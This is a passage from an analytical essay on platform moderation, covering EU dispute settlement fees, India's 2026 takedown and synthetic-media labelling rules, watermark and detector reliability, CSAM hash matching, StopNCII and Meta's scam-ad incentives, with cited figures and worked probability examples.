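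How these bodies are funded may also affect their decisions. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, trace the system's design to a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec. In the experiment, users paid a fee large enough to matter and got it back only if they won, and the dispute body's decision bound the platform. Under those conditions, platforms made more accurate decisions. The final Act made decisions non-binding and the user's fee small and optional. Since users can choose their body, competition drove the fee to zero. Appeals Centre Europe announced a €5 charge but never collected it, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026.

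Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system now rewards volume over quality. They draw on the experience of an industry working group whose members pay the fees, and Eder and Russo work for a body that receives them, so both sides have a financial interest. The argument about fees is still plausible, because a body that earns its income from disputes has some reason to please the people who bring them, and bad-faith users can complain for free. Nobody has yet tested whether fees have changed the outcomes, and Sullivan and colleagues call for an empirical study.

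The Commission has begun to respond. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an outside study it procured that came out on 13 November 2026, found the system operational but listed problems with fees, the exchange of case information and platforms' compliance with decisions. On 30 November the Commission made binding Meta's promises to give Facebook and Instagram users accessible ways to report illegal content and to appeal (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. On 4 December the Commission asked the public for evidence on how the Act is working, including its rules on notices, complaints and dispute settlement (The Brussels Times, *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes*, 2026).

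## India's three-hour rule and the duty to label synthetic media

In Europe, most of the delay came before anyone reported a post, so a shorter deadline after the report would have gained little. In February 2026, India tried to reduce the delay both before and after a report. It cut the time platforms have to act on an official order to three hours, compared with 24 hours under the old German limit for obvious cases. It also required the largest platforms to find out whether an upload is synthetic before publishing it. This second duty could in principle stop a fake before anyone sees it, if platforms can recognise it.

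### The deadlines

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the changes on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They amend the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which set the conditions under which a host keeps its safe harbour, the Indian counterpart of the American immunities. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, gives the old and new limits:

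| What starts the clock | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual images, or impersonation, including morphed pictures | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint by a user | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit is the one that matters to the victim of a fake nude. In the earlier example of a fake posted on a Friday evening and reported on Monday at noon, an American host could leave the picture up for 114 hours, while an Indian host would have to remove it within 68 hours of posting. The shorter limit is a real gain for her, but the picture had already been up for 66 hours when she reported it.

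Two hours also leaves a host almost no time to check anything. Under the new rules, a host doesn't lose its safe harbour by removing material to comply with them, even with automated tools. Refusing a notice puts that protection at risk. Deleting is therefore the safe choice, as it is under the Take It Down Act, but the host has far less time to consider alternatives.

### Declare, verify, label

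The rules cover "synthetically generated information", which means audio or visual material that a computer has made or altered so that it looks real and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take as genuine. The definition includes cloned voices and realistic pictures of events that never happened, but not a cartoon of a minister. Routine editing, such as colour correction or compression, is exempt, as are good-faith teaching materials and accessibility tools. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that these exemptions were missing from the draft of October 2025. The draft would also have required a label covering at least 10 per cent of the picture or of the audio's running time, whereas the final version requires only that the label be prominent.

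Services that let people make or share synthetic material must use reasonable technical measures to block some kinds, including child abuse material, NCII and other sexual content, forged documents, help with obtaining explosives or weapons, and false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. All other synthetic material may circulate, but it must carry a visible label or spoken notice and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata identifying the tool that made it. Services may not offer users a way to remove these marks.

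The line between synthetic media that platforms must block and media they must label is awkward to draw. A realistic fake of a politician confessing to theft might deceive without a label and be obvious satire with one, so whether a platform must block or label the fake may depend on whether it has already labelled it.

Platforms with more than five million registered users in India have a further duty under Rule 4(1A). Before an item goes live, they must:

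1. ask the uploader to declare whether it is synthetic
2. use technical measures to check the answer
3. label the item if the answer, or the check, shows that it is.

A platform that knowingly allows unlawful synthetic material is treated as failing in its duty of care. SCC Online (2026), a legal publisher, interprets the rules as also making platforms responsible for ensuring that no synthetic material appears without a declaration or a label.

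Honest users will mostly answer the first question correctly, but someone uploading a fake nude will answer "no", so the scheme depends on the second step to catch the upload.

### Five million restrictions

The most visible change since February has little to do with synthetic media. The amendments also rewrote Rule 4(4), under which large platforms only had to "endeavour" to use automated tools. The platforms must now use such tools to find and remove anything "exactly identical" to material that an official order has already covered.

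Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta attributes the jump to automated detection of identical copies, not to a rise in legal requests. But official notices also rose sharply. *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (Business Today, 2026) reports that agencies sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July, over 82 per cent of them from state governments. The government's press office linked all the addresses to cybercrime and other unlawful activity.

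Even if all those addresses had gone to Meta, the company would have restricted about 18 items for each. The ratio is rough because the periods don't quite match, but a mistaken order now does many times the damage it used to, much like a false reference copy in YouTube's Content ID. None of the totals separates synthetic media from other content. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the same half-year, a record for India. It gives no details of any automated removal. X has not published recent figures.

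Before this system, a ministry that wanted a post blocked had to use Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2015 because it confined blocking to narrow grounds and gave speakers a chance to be heard. Since 2023, federal and state agencies, including the police, have been able to send notices over a breach of any law, and since 2024 they have sent them through a government website called Sahyog. X, which calls the site a "censorship portal", lost a challenge to it in the Karnataka High Court in September 2025, and the dispute continues. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) cites reports that Meta has connected its own systems to Sahyog so that requests go through without any employee reading them. The three-hour deadline, which applies at any time of day, gives companies a clear reason to do this.

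Two cases before the Delhi High Court challenge Rule 4(4) itself. LiveLaw, a legal news site, sued after Instagram took down its short videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice on 19 November. On 25 November the youth wing of the opposition Congress party filed its own petition, which *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes as a challenge to the rule's constitutional validity. The petition concerns posts that Meta made unavailable in India between 29 September and 23 November, including a birthday greeting, a wedding invitation and a tribute. According to the petition, the posts have in common only the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition.

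The petitioners are a political party with state elections coming early next year, and no court has yet tested their account. If it is right, the posts don't seem to fit the description "100% identical copies". An official order may have named a photograph of Gandhi, and software may then have found that photograph in every greeting that used it, even though the posts differed. A looser matching threshold would produce the same result. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because the notices to users cited only an automated system and legal requirements. Meta usually tells people which authority asked for a restriction, but it doesn't in India and six other places, mainly for legal reasons. Surya (2026), in *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*, reports that an information request about notices sent through Sahyog went unanswered.

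Other complaints come from people without a party to represent them. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) lists a political cartoonist whose Instagram account was restricted from September to October, and posts about a memoir by Sonia Gandhi, a former Congress president. By mid-October, the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian digital rights group, had documented more than 200 removals connected with anti-government protests.

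Meta opposed the party's petition on 3 December, arguing that the petitioner should have gone to Meta's grievance officer first, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026). The judges adjourned the case to 18 January. The rules give the grievance officer up to seven days to answer an ordinary complaint, compared with three hours for the removal. The amended rule requires human oversight of the tools and periodic review for accuracy and bias. Neither Meta nor the government seems to have published a review.

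Copy-matching finds only copies of what an official has already condemned. The man's fake of his colleague is a new file, so to recognise it the platform needs evidence that a model made it. The platform can look for that evidence in three places.

### Signed metadata

The first is information attached to the file. The main standard for this is Content Credentials, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a participating generator makes an image, it writes a short record identifying the tool that made the image. It then adds a hash of the image, a fingerprint that changes completely if even one pixel changes, and signs the record with a private key. A platform that receives the file recomputes the hash, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the signature belongs to a company on its list of trusted signers.

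A valid signature is very strong evidence, since nobody can forge it without the key. A missing signature is almost no evidence, because a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many apps discard metadata when they compress a file for sending. The Indian rules call for "permanent" metadata, but the owner of an ordinary file can remove any record stored in it.

Some developers use a simpler mark, a metadata field that records how an image was made. IPTC, the standards body for news media, maintains the field, and Meta's image generator fills it in. The field itself is not signed, so anyone with free software can delete it or add it to a genuine photograph.

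All of this depends on developers choosing to take part, and the developer of an app built to undress people has no reason to sign the app's output.

### Invisible watermarks

A watermark puts the mark into the picture's pixels, so it survives a screenshot. A simple version uses a secret pattern that randomly assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. The generator raises or lowers each pixel's brightness by one unit on a scale of 256 to match the pattern, a change nobody can see. To check a picture, the holder of the pattern subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by that pixel's +1 or −1, and averages the products. This average is near 1 for a marked picture and near 0 for an unmarked one, because without the mark the positive and negative products cancel.

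The reliability of this check depends on the number of pixels. If brightness typically varies by 50 units across a picture of a million pixels, chance moves the mean by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05, so a result of 1 is twenty times the usual chance variation. In a crop of 10,000 pixels, chance moves the mean by about 0.5, and about one unmarked picture in forty would look marked. The checker also has to realign the pattern after any cropping or resizing. Commercial schemes such as Google's SynthID are much more sophisticated and tolerate more editing, but they also weaken as people alter the picture.

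To detect a watermark, a platform needs the developer to insert it and to share the means of reading it. If every developer keeps its own secret pattern, the platform must run a separate check for each. Openly released models are harder to handle because the watermark is usually added by software that the user controls. Users of the original Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, could turn off its watermark by deleting one line of code.

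In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors covering thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one of them. Two years earlier, Mozilla's *In Transparency We Trust* had judged that none of the most common ways of marking AI content was adequate.

### Detection software

The remaining method, a classifier, needs no help from the developer. Engineers train it on large numbers of real and synthetic files until it learns the statistical traces that generators leave, such as odd textures or regularities in the noise. The classifier then scores each new file, and the platform chooses the score above which it treats a file as fake.

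The classifier recognises only the output of generators it was trained on, and the traces it detects are faint. Compression, which every social network applies, can erase them. Scores on laboratory sets are therefore a poor guide to performance on a real feed. The best-known attempt to measure the difference is Deepfake-Eval-2024, which the non-profit TrueMedia.org and its collaborators released in 2025. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates fake from real, leading open-source detectors scored 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than they had on earlier test sets.

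Commercial detectors did better, as did open ones that were trained further on the new material, though none matched human forensic analysts. The test is now almost two years behind the generators, so I would not use its figures to judge how any particular product performs today. But the reason for the drop still applies, because detectors are first exposed to new generators after those generators are in use.

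### What the audits found

Files that already carry a marker are the easiest to label, and Indicator has tested twice whether platforms label them. In October 2025 it published 516 posts of AI-made images and video over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such material. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only what its own in-app tool had made, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

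For the second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform it was posted to. IPTC points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, yet its generator did not seem to attach Content Credentials.

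Indicator wasn't testing compliance with Indian law, and the rules had been in force for only a month. But its files came from three large companies that say they support labelling, and it didn't hide their origin. Someone who wants to deceive would choose a tool that leaves no mark, so the share of malicious fakes that are labelled is probably well below these figures.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, looked instead at search results. About half of the posts with synthetic images in TikTok's results carried a label. Instagram's results included only 13 such posts, and three of them (23 per cent) carried one.

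### Why a good detector is mostly wrong

A platform that can't rely on marks could run a detector on everything. Suppose 1 upload in 1,000 is synthetic, and the detector catches 95 per cent of synthetic items and wrongly flags 2 per cent of real ones. Those detection rates are generous for material from a live feed.

Of 100,000 uploads, 100 are synthetic and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the 99,900 real ones, which is 1,998. Of the 2,093 flags, 95 are right, or about 1 in 22. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads that are synthetic (the base rate), *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of real items it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

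*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The detector stays the same in every row below, and only the base rate changes.

| Synthetic share of uploads | Flags that are right | Real items flagged, per 100,000 uploads | Synthetic items missed, per 100,000 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 1,998 | 5 |
| 1% | 32% | 1,980 | 50 |
| 10% | 84% | 1,800 | 500 |
| 50% | 98% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

As synthetic material becomes more common, flags become more reliable, but the number of fakes that go undetected grows proportionally. On a service where synthetic uploads are still rare, requiring the platform to act on every flag would mostly harm people who had posted real photographs. A wrong "AI-generated" label on a holiday picture is an irritation, but on footage of police violence it could discredit the evidence. Wrongly removing a post is worse, and the Indian rules require platforms to block content in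 the prohibited class.

Signed metadata misses more synthetic items than a detector does but wrongly marks far fewer real ones. Suppose it catches only 67 of the 100 synthetic items and wrongly marks one real item in a million. Nearly every flag would then be right, even at the lowest base rate. A sensible platform would label an item automatically when a valid signature marks it as synthetic, and would use a detector's score to choose items for human review if it has the staff.

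Most synthetic media is harmless, so even a perfect detector wouldn't show platforms which items to remove. If half of all uploads were synthetic and 1 in 1,000 uploads were an unlawful fake, the detector would flag 500 items for every one that should come down.

### China's graded labels

China has required labels since 1 September 2025, under measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration and three other state bodies. Services that generate content must add a visible or audible label where the public could be misled, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must then check the metadata of what users post. If it shows that the item is synthetic, the platform tells viewers so. If the metadata doesn't show this but the uploader declares the item synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of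 generation, it labels the item as suspected. India's scheme has no equivalent of the last two labels, which acknowledge uncertainty and do less harm when wrong than a wrong "AI-generated" label. The Chinese rules also let a generator supply a file without the visible label to a user who asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, as long as the service keeps a record for at least six months. When someone posts a file from an unmarked tool and declares nothing, a Chinese platform has to look for traces of generation with the same detectors as an Indian one.

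## Matching known child abuse images when new ones can be generated

India's duty to remove "exactly identical" copies relies on a technique that platforms had already used for more than a decade against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images and videos of children. Hosts should be able to control CSAM better than any other kind of material, because possessing it is a crime in most countries, no uploader can claim that the child consented, and hardly any large host wants it. Companies, charities and police forces also share lists of files to look for. If generative models weaken control even of CSAM, they will probably weaken it more for adult images and faked advertisements.

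### Fingerprints and thresholds

The hash in Content Credentials changes completely when one pixel changes. A seal needs that property, but social networks resize and compress most of the pictures they receive, so a hash of that kind would miss most copies. Matching software uses a perceptual hash instead, which changes only slightly when the picture does. A simple textbook version works like this:

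1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. Compare each square with the one to its right, and write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if it is not. This gives a fingerprint of 64 digits.
3. Count the positions at which this fingerprint differs from each one on the list.
4. Report a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

With a very low threshold, the software misses copies that compression has altered. With a high one, it matches pictures that have nothing to do with each other. To see how fast the second error grows, suppose that two unrelated pictures agree at each position with probability one half, like a pair of coin tosses. The chance that they differ in at most *t* of the 64 positions is then

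(C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,*t*)) / 2^64

where C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 64. Each upload faces that chance once for every entry on the list. The list used here has 12.1 million entries, the number that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, shared with companies at the end of 2025.

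| Positions allowed to differ | Chance that one unrelated pair matches | Innocent uploads, per million, that match something on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | about 5 |
| 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | about 3,400 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | about 114,000 |

Accidental matches would be more common than the table implies because real pictures are not random, and many have a bright sky above darker ground. Working systems use longer fingerprints (256 digits in PDQ, which Meta has published), and these tolerate far more small changes before false matches become a problem.

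A wrong entry on NCMEC's hash list would do the same kind of damage as a bad reference file in YouTube's Content ID. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash. Seventy-eight companies had chosen to use the list.

### From the platform to the police

When an American photo service finds a match, it knows of suspected CSAM and federal law requires it to report this to NCMEC's CyberTipline. A useful report includes the file, the user's details and information indicating a location. NCMEC's systems check whether it has received the file before. If not, an analyst may label the file by content and the child's apparent age, which helps police decide what to open first.

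NCMEC then works out which police force should get the report. It labels a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on, and "informational" if details are missing or the image is viral and many people have already reported it. American cases go mainly to regional task forces on internet crimes against children. The others go to police in some 170 countries and territories.

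NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing 61.8 million files. About 170,000 of the reports came from the public and the rest from companies. Just over 300 companies filed reports, and five of them filed more than three quarters. The user was outside the United States in 77 per cent of reports. NCMEC counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the year's total, so the two counts presumably overlap or include older reports. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent. More than a tenth of company reports lacked enough information to show where the offence took place.

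Matching software recognises copies of known images, so analysts do not have to look at them again and have more time for pictures of children nobody has found yet. Of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies reported, 21.2 million were unique, so about 62 per cent were repeats. Pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

Hosts remove images fairly quickly once somebody sends a notice. NCMEC sent hosts more than 172,000 notices in 2025, and the pictures came down after 2.6 days on average. The *Annual Report* of INHOPE, the international network of hotlines that take such reports, puts removal at up to 41 days where the network has no local member and as little as 1.4 days where it has one. These are extremes, so the typical gap is smaller. heise online's *Illegal content on the internet* (2026) reports that in Germany the share of material removed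 within a week, out of all that the eco hotline judged illegal, fell below 70 per cent for the first time, though almost all of it was gone after four weeks. None of these figures includes the time before anyone noticed the picture.

### What the count of AI reports contains

Totals like these measure how much companies report, not how much abuse there is. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking to NCMEC rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, mainly because the REPORT Act, passed in between, made such reports mandatory. Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, compiled disclosures from 16 American platforms and NCMEC to test how reliable such numbers are, and objected to alarmist talk of an "explosion".

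The number of reports that mention generative AI needs the same care. NCMEC counted 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon AI Services filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after it detected possible CSAM in data sets for training AI models, and those reports held nothing that could lead police to an offender or a victim. A report of this kind concerns pictures that a developer has collected. Nobody need have generated anything. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now leaves Amazon's reports out and gives a total of more than 400,000:

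| What the 2025 report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data (without Amazon's) | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed instructions, trying to generate CSAM | 30,000+ |
| Users who put a CSAM file into an AI tool without typed instructions | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as abuse through chat | 3,000+ |
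| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 200,000+ |

Growth since 2024 is therefore about sixfold, not twenty-two-fold. Even the smaller total is uncertain, because half of it falls in the last row. That row was 133,000 in NCMEC's first breakdown, published in March in *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

The count of files is more reliable. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted them marked just over 11,000 as AI-generated, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have made up only about 0.3 per cent of the images and videos NCMEC received that year. The 158,000 is a minimum, because staff can label only the files they look at and recognise as AI-generated.

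### The Internet Watch Foundation's findings

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, search the web for CSAM and assess what they find. The IWF's figures leave out training data and chat logs, so they are a better guide to what people post. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024. Of these, 3,443 were videos. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) adds that 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43 per cent of other videos.

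The remaining 4,586 were still images, about 1 per cent of the 449,298 that the IWF acted on that year. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that analysts found 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the average pace of 2025. Children are also reporting fakes more often. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, Report Remove, a British service for under-18s, received 420 reports in those six months from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated a picture of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those pictures may have been made with ordinary editing software.

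Analysts are also losing one way of telling which images are synthetic. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes how they used to rely on a glossy, airbrushed look, but many AI images in 2025 were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Some synthetic images have probably been counted in the other 99 per cent.

### Why a list cannot contain a new picture

Matching software computes a hash from a picture and compares it with a list of hashes of known images, so a newly generated picture won't be on the list. The IWF adds realistic AI images to its hash list once analysts have assessed them, but this helps only if someone posts the same picture again.

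Suppose people post a picture *n* times in all, and it joins the list of known images after the *k*th posting. Matching can then stop at most a share 1 − *k*/*n* of the postings, however accurate the software is. If a picture circulates for years and is posted 10,000 times, joining the list after 50, the share is 99.5 per cent. If it is posted three times and joins the list after the first, the share is 67 per cent. If its maker posts it once and nobody reposts it, the share is zero.

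Matching known images is less effective when people who once had to trade old files can make new ones. The IWF found subscription sites that rent out AI models of particular children, some of them clearly based on known victims, so that customers can generate their own images. A list of known files does little against these sites because the images their customers make are new.

Most files are still old ones, with repeats making up 62 per cent in NCMEC's figures, and that alone makes matching worth having. AI services can also check the files their users upload against the list of known images. Some of the 145,000 reports about CSAM files in AI tools may have come from such checks, but NCMEC does not count them separately.

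### Classifiers, and a father in San Francisco

A platform needs a classifier to find material that nobody has seen before. Unlike a detector of synthetic media, the classifier doesn't have to decide whether a model made the picture, and British law treats a realistic fake like a photograph anyway. It probably helps real children most, because a new photograph can mean that somebody is abusing a child now. The Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, says its members use hashing as a core input and combine it with AI-supported tools for emerging abuse. Police also use such software, and Thorn (2026), an American non-profit, counts 1,046 agencies that use its tools for detecting child victims.

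When Google identifies new CSAM, it may add a hash of it to its own store so that it can find copies later.

A classifier makes more mistakes than a matcher, and because CSAM is a tiny share of uploads, most of its flags can be wrong. Suppose 1 upload in 100,000 is CSAM, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of it while wrongly flagging 1 lawful picture in 10,000. Out of 100 million uploads, it would find 900 of the 1,000 abusive pictures and flag about 10,000 lawful ones, so about eleven in every twelve flags would be wrong. The wrongly flagged pictures would mostly be family photographs of children in the bath or on the beach, and a wrong flag can lead to a police visit.

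In August 2022 Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, had lost his Google account over medical photographs of his young son. In February 2021 a nurse had asked for pictures of the boy's groin infection before a video consultation. Mark's phone copied them to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them, and two days later Google closed the account. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and his phone number, since Google was also his mobile provider. Police obtained warrants for his data, and the investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark's phone and email no longer worked, so the investigator had been unable to reach him. Google still refused to restore the account, and told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash in the pictures.

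Hill found a second father, in Houston, with nearly the same story. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such errors happen, but they show a weakness in human review, the usual safeguard, because a reviewer who sees only the picture doesn't know why it was taken. A hash list would not have flagged either father, since their pictures were new.

### Why American law leaves the search to the platforms

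A legislature could require every host to use matching, but American law does not. Only 78 companies take NCMEC's hash list, although more than 2,000 are registered to file reports. Some of the others use different lists or host nothing that needs checking, but a voluntary system still misses hosts that choose not to check.

The Fourth Amendment is an obstacle to requiring platforms to scan users' files, because it bars unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies. If a platform scans voluntarily, prosecutors can use what it finds. If the state requires the scan, a court may treat the platform as the state's agent and the scan as a warrantless search, and may then exclude the evidence. A requirement could therefore make it harder to convict offenders whom voluntary scans would have caught.

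In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court held that investigators needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed, even though Google's scanning was voluntary.

In September 2025 the FTC and the state of Utah settled a case accusing Aylo, which runs Pornhub, of hosting thousands of items of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery while claiming to prohibit both. Aylo agreed to pay Utah $5 million, plus $10 million if it breaks the terms, and to monitor for such material under an order that a federal judge approved. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argued in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC's War On Porn* (2025) that the order turns Aylo's scans into government searches and will let accused offenders go free, though she accepts that reducing such material on big pornography sites is a worthwhile aim.

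Her mechanism is sound, but the prediction is stronger than the argument supports. Aylo used matching software before the order and has commercial reasons to keep using it, so prosecutors can argue that it would have searched anyway. They can also argue that it consented to the order. But a defence lawyer in an Aylo case can now show the court a signed federal order requiring the search, which is more useful than anything most other platforms have given defendants.

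Britain has no such constitutional rule, and Ofcom can require hash matching, which Congress has avoided mandating. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that Ofcom extended the requirement to more services, including pornography sites, in November 2026. The European Union is still negotiating its own regulation.

### StopNCII: fingerprints from the victims

There is no equivalent of NCMEC's reviewed list for intimate images of adults, because an analyst can't tell from a picture whether the person in it objects. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs through its Revenge Porn Helpline, lets people submit hashes of intimate images of themselves. They select an image on their phone or computer, software there computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with what their users upload. According to SWGfL, the platform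 reviews any match against its own policy, then decides whether to remove the image and block further copies.

That review matters more for StopNCII's hashes than for CSAM hashes. NCMEC's analysts check a file before its hash is added to the list, but nobody at StopNCII sees the picture. A malicious user could submit the hash of a performer's lawful photograph, and only the platform's reviewer could prevent its removal.

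According to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), StopNCII had handled over 785,000 cases by November 2025, and its hashes covered 2 million images, 97 per cent more than a year earlier. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat, Bumble, OnlyFans, Pornhub and Microsoft's Bing already took part. Bluesky, F2F.com and SafetyKit had just joined, and Google had said it would use the hashes in its search engine. The small foreign sites that were slowest to respond in the Michigan research have no obvious reason to sign up.

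The service's home page, *Stop Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*, also reports over 300,000 images removed, with a success rate above 90 per cent. These figures are for the Revenge Porn Helpline, which has supported victims since 2015. They do not include uploads that partner platforms caught through StopNCII's hashes, and without that number nobody outside the platforms can tell how often the 2 million hashes have stopped an upload.

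NCMEC runs a similar service for pictures of people under 18, also called Take It Down. In 2025, it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos.

StopNCII works best for a woman whose former partner threatens to post a picture that she also has, because she can submit its hash before he posts it. She needs a copy of a fake to submit its hash too, but she will seldom have one until somebody has posted it or sent it to her. She also has to submit a separate hash for each fake, just as she has to make a separate request for each under the Take It Down Act.

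## Scam advertisements that use faked celebrities

Platforms can police ads much more easily than they can check uploads against lists of known pictures, because they can review an ad before it runs, find out who is paying and refuse the money. But they also have a financial incentive to accept it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earned almost all of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from ads.

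Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham examined four years of internal Meta documents and published their findings in November and December 2025. Their articles, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, are unusually direct evidence of a platform's financial incentives. The totals they report cover all scam ads, and often ads for illegal casinos and banned goods too. The articles give no separate total for ads with a faked face or voice, although AI-made celebrity endorsements were among the ads that upset Japanese regulators in 2024.

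### From an account to a victim

Suppose a fraudster has a video in which a famous investor seems to recommend a savings club.

1. **Account.** He opens a Facebook account with an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. He can also rent an account from an advertising agency. Accounts from Meta's leading Chinese partners are worth more to him because their ads stay up after software flags them, until a Meta employee has looked. That can take days, or never happen.
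2. **Review.** Meta's software estimates how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster, then blocks him, charges him more or lets him through.
3. **Targeting.** He chooses countries and a budget. Meta auctions each advertising slot and steers his ad towards people likely to respond, so someone who clicks on one scam ad will probably see more.
4. **Victim.** The ad leads to a website or a WhatsApp group, where someone posing as an adviser asks for money. In March 2025 American prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from the promoters of one such scheme, which used WhatsApp groups to sell people stock at inflated prices.

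Horwitz tried the route himself with ads promising a 10 per cent weekly return. He told three agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, and all three took him on for a set-up fee of $30 or less and a slightly higher commission. The first ads went live within 20 minutes. In a week, the ads reached more than 20,000 people and drew over three dozen enquiries, which he answered by explaining that he was a journalist. Meta's AI tool, Advantage+, had offered him ten new versions of the ad, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", but he turned them down.

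The test shows how easy the route was, but not how often fraudsters succeed with it. Horwitz also didn't use a celebrity's face, so the test didn't evaluate Meta's checks for impersonation.

### The 95 per cent threshold

In late 2024 Meta's staff projected that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud, and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these alone.

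Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. To see what that threshold implies, let *q* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *W* the harm of banning an honest one and *V* the harm of leaving a fraudster in place. Banning does less expected harm when *qV* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, which is the same as

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *V*)

A threshold of 0.95 is right only if *W*, the harm from blocking an honest ad, is 19 times *V*, the harm from letting a scam ad run. That is hard to defend when an honest shop loses some sales until it appeals and a victim can lose her savings. But if the platform bears none of the victim's loss, it has little reason to count *V*, and a very high threshold makes commercial sense.

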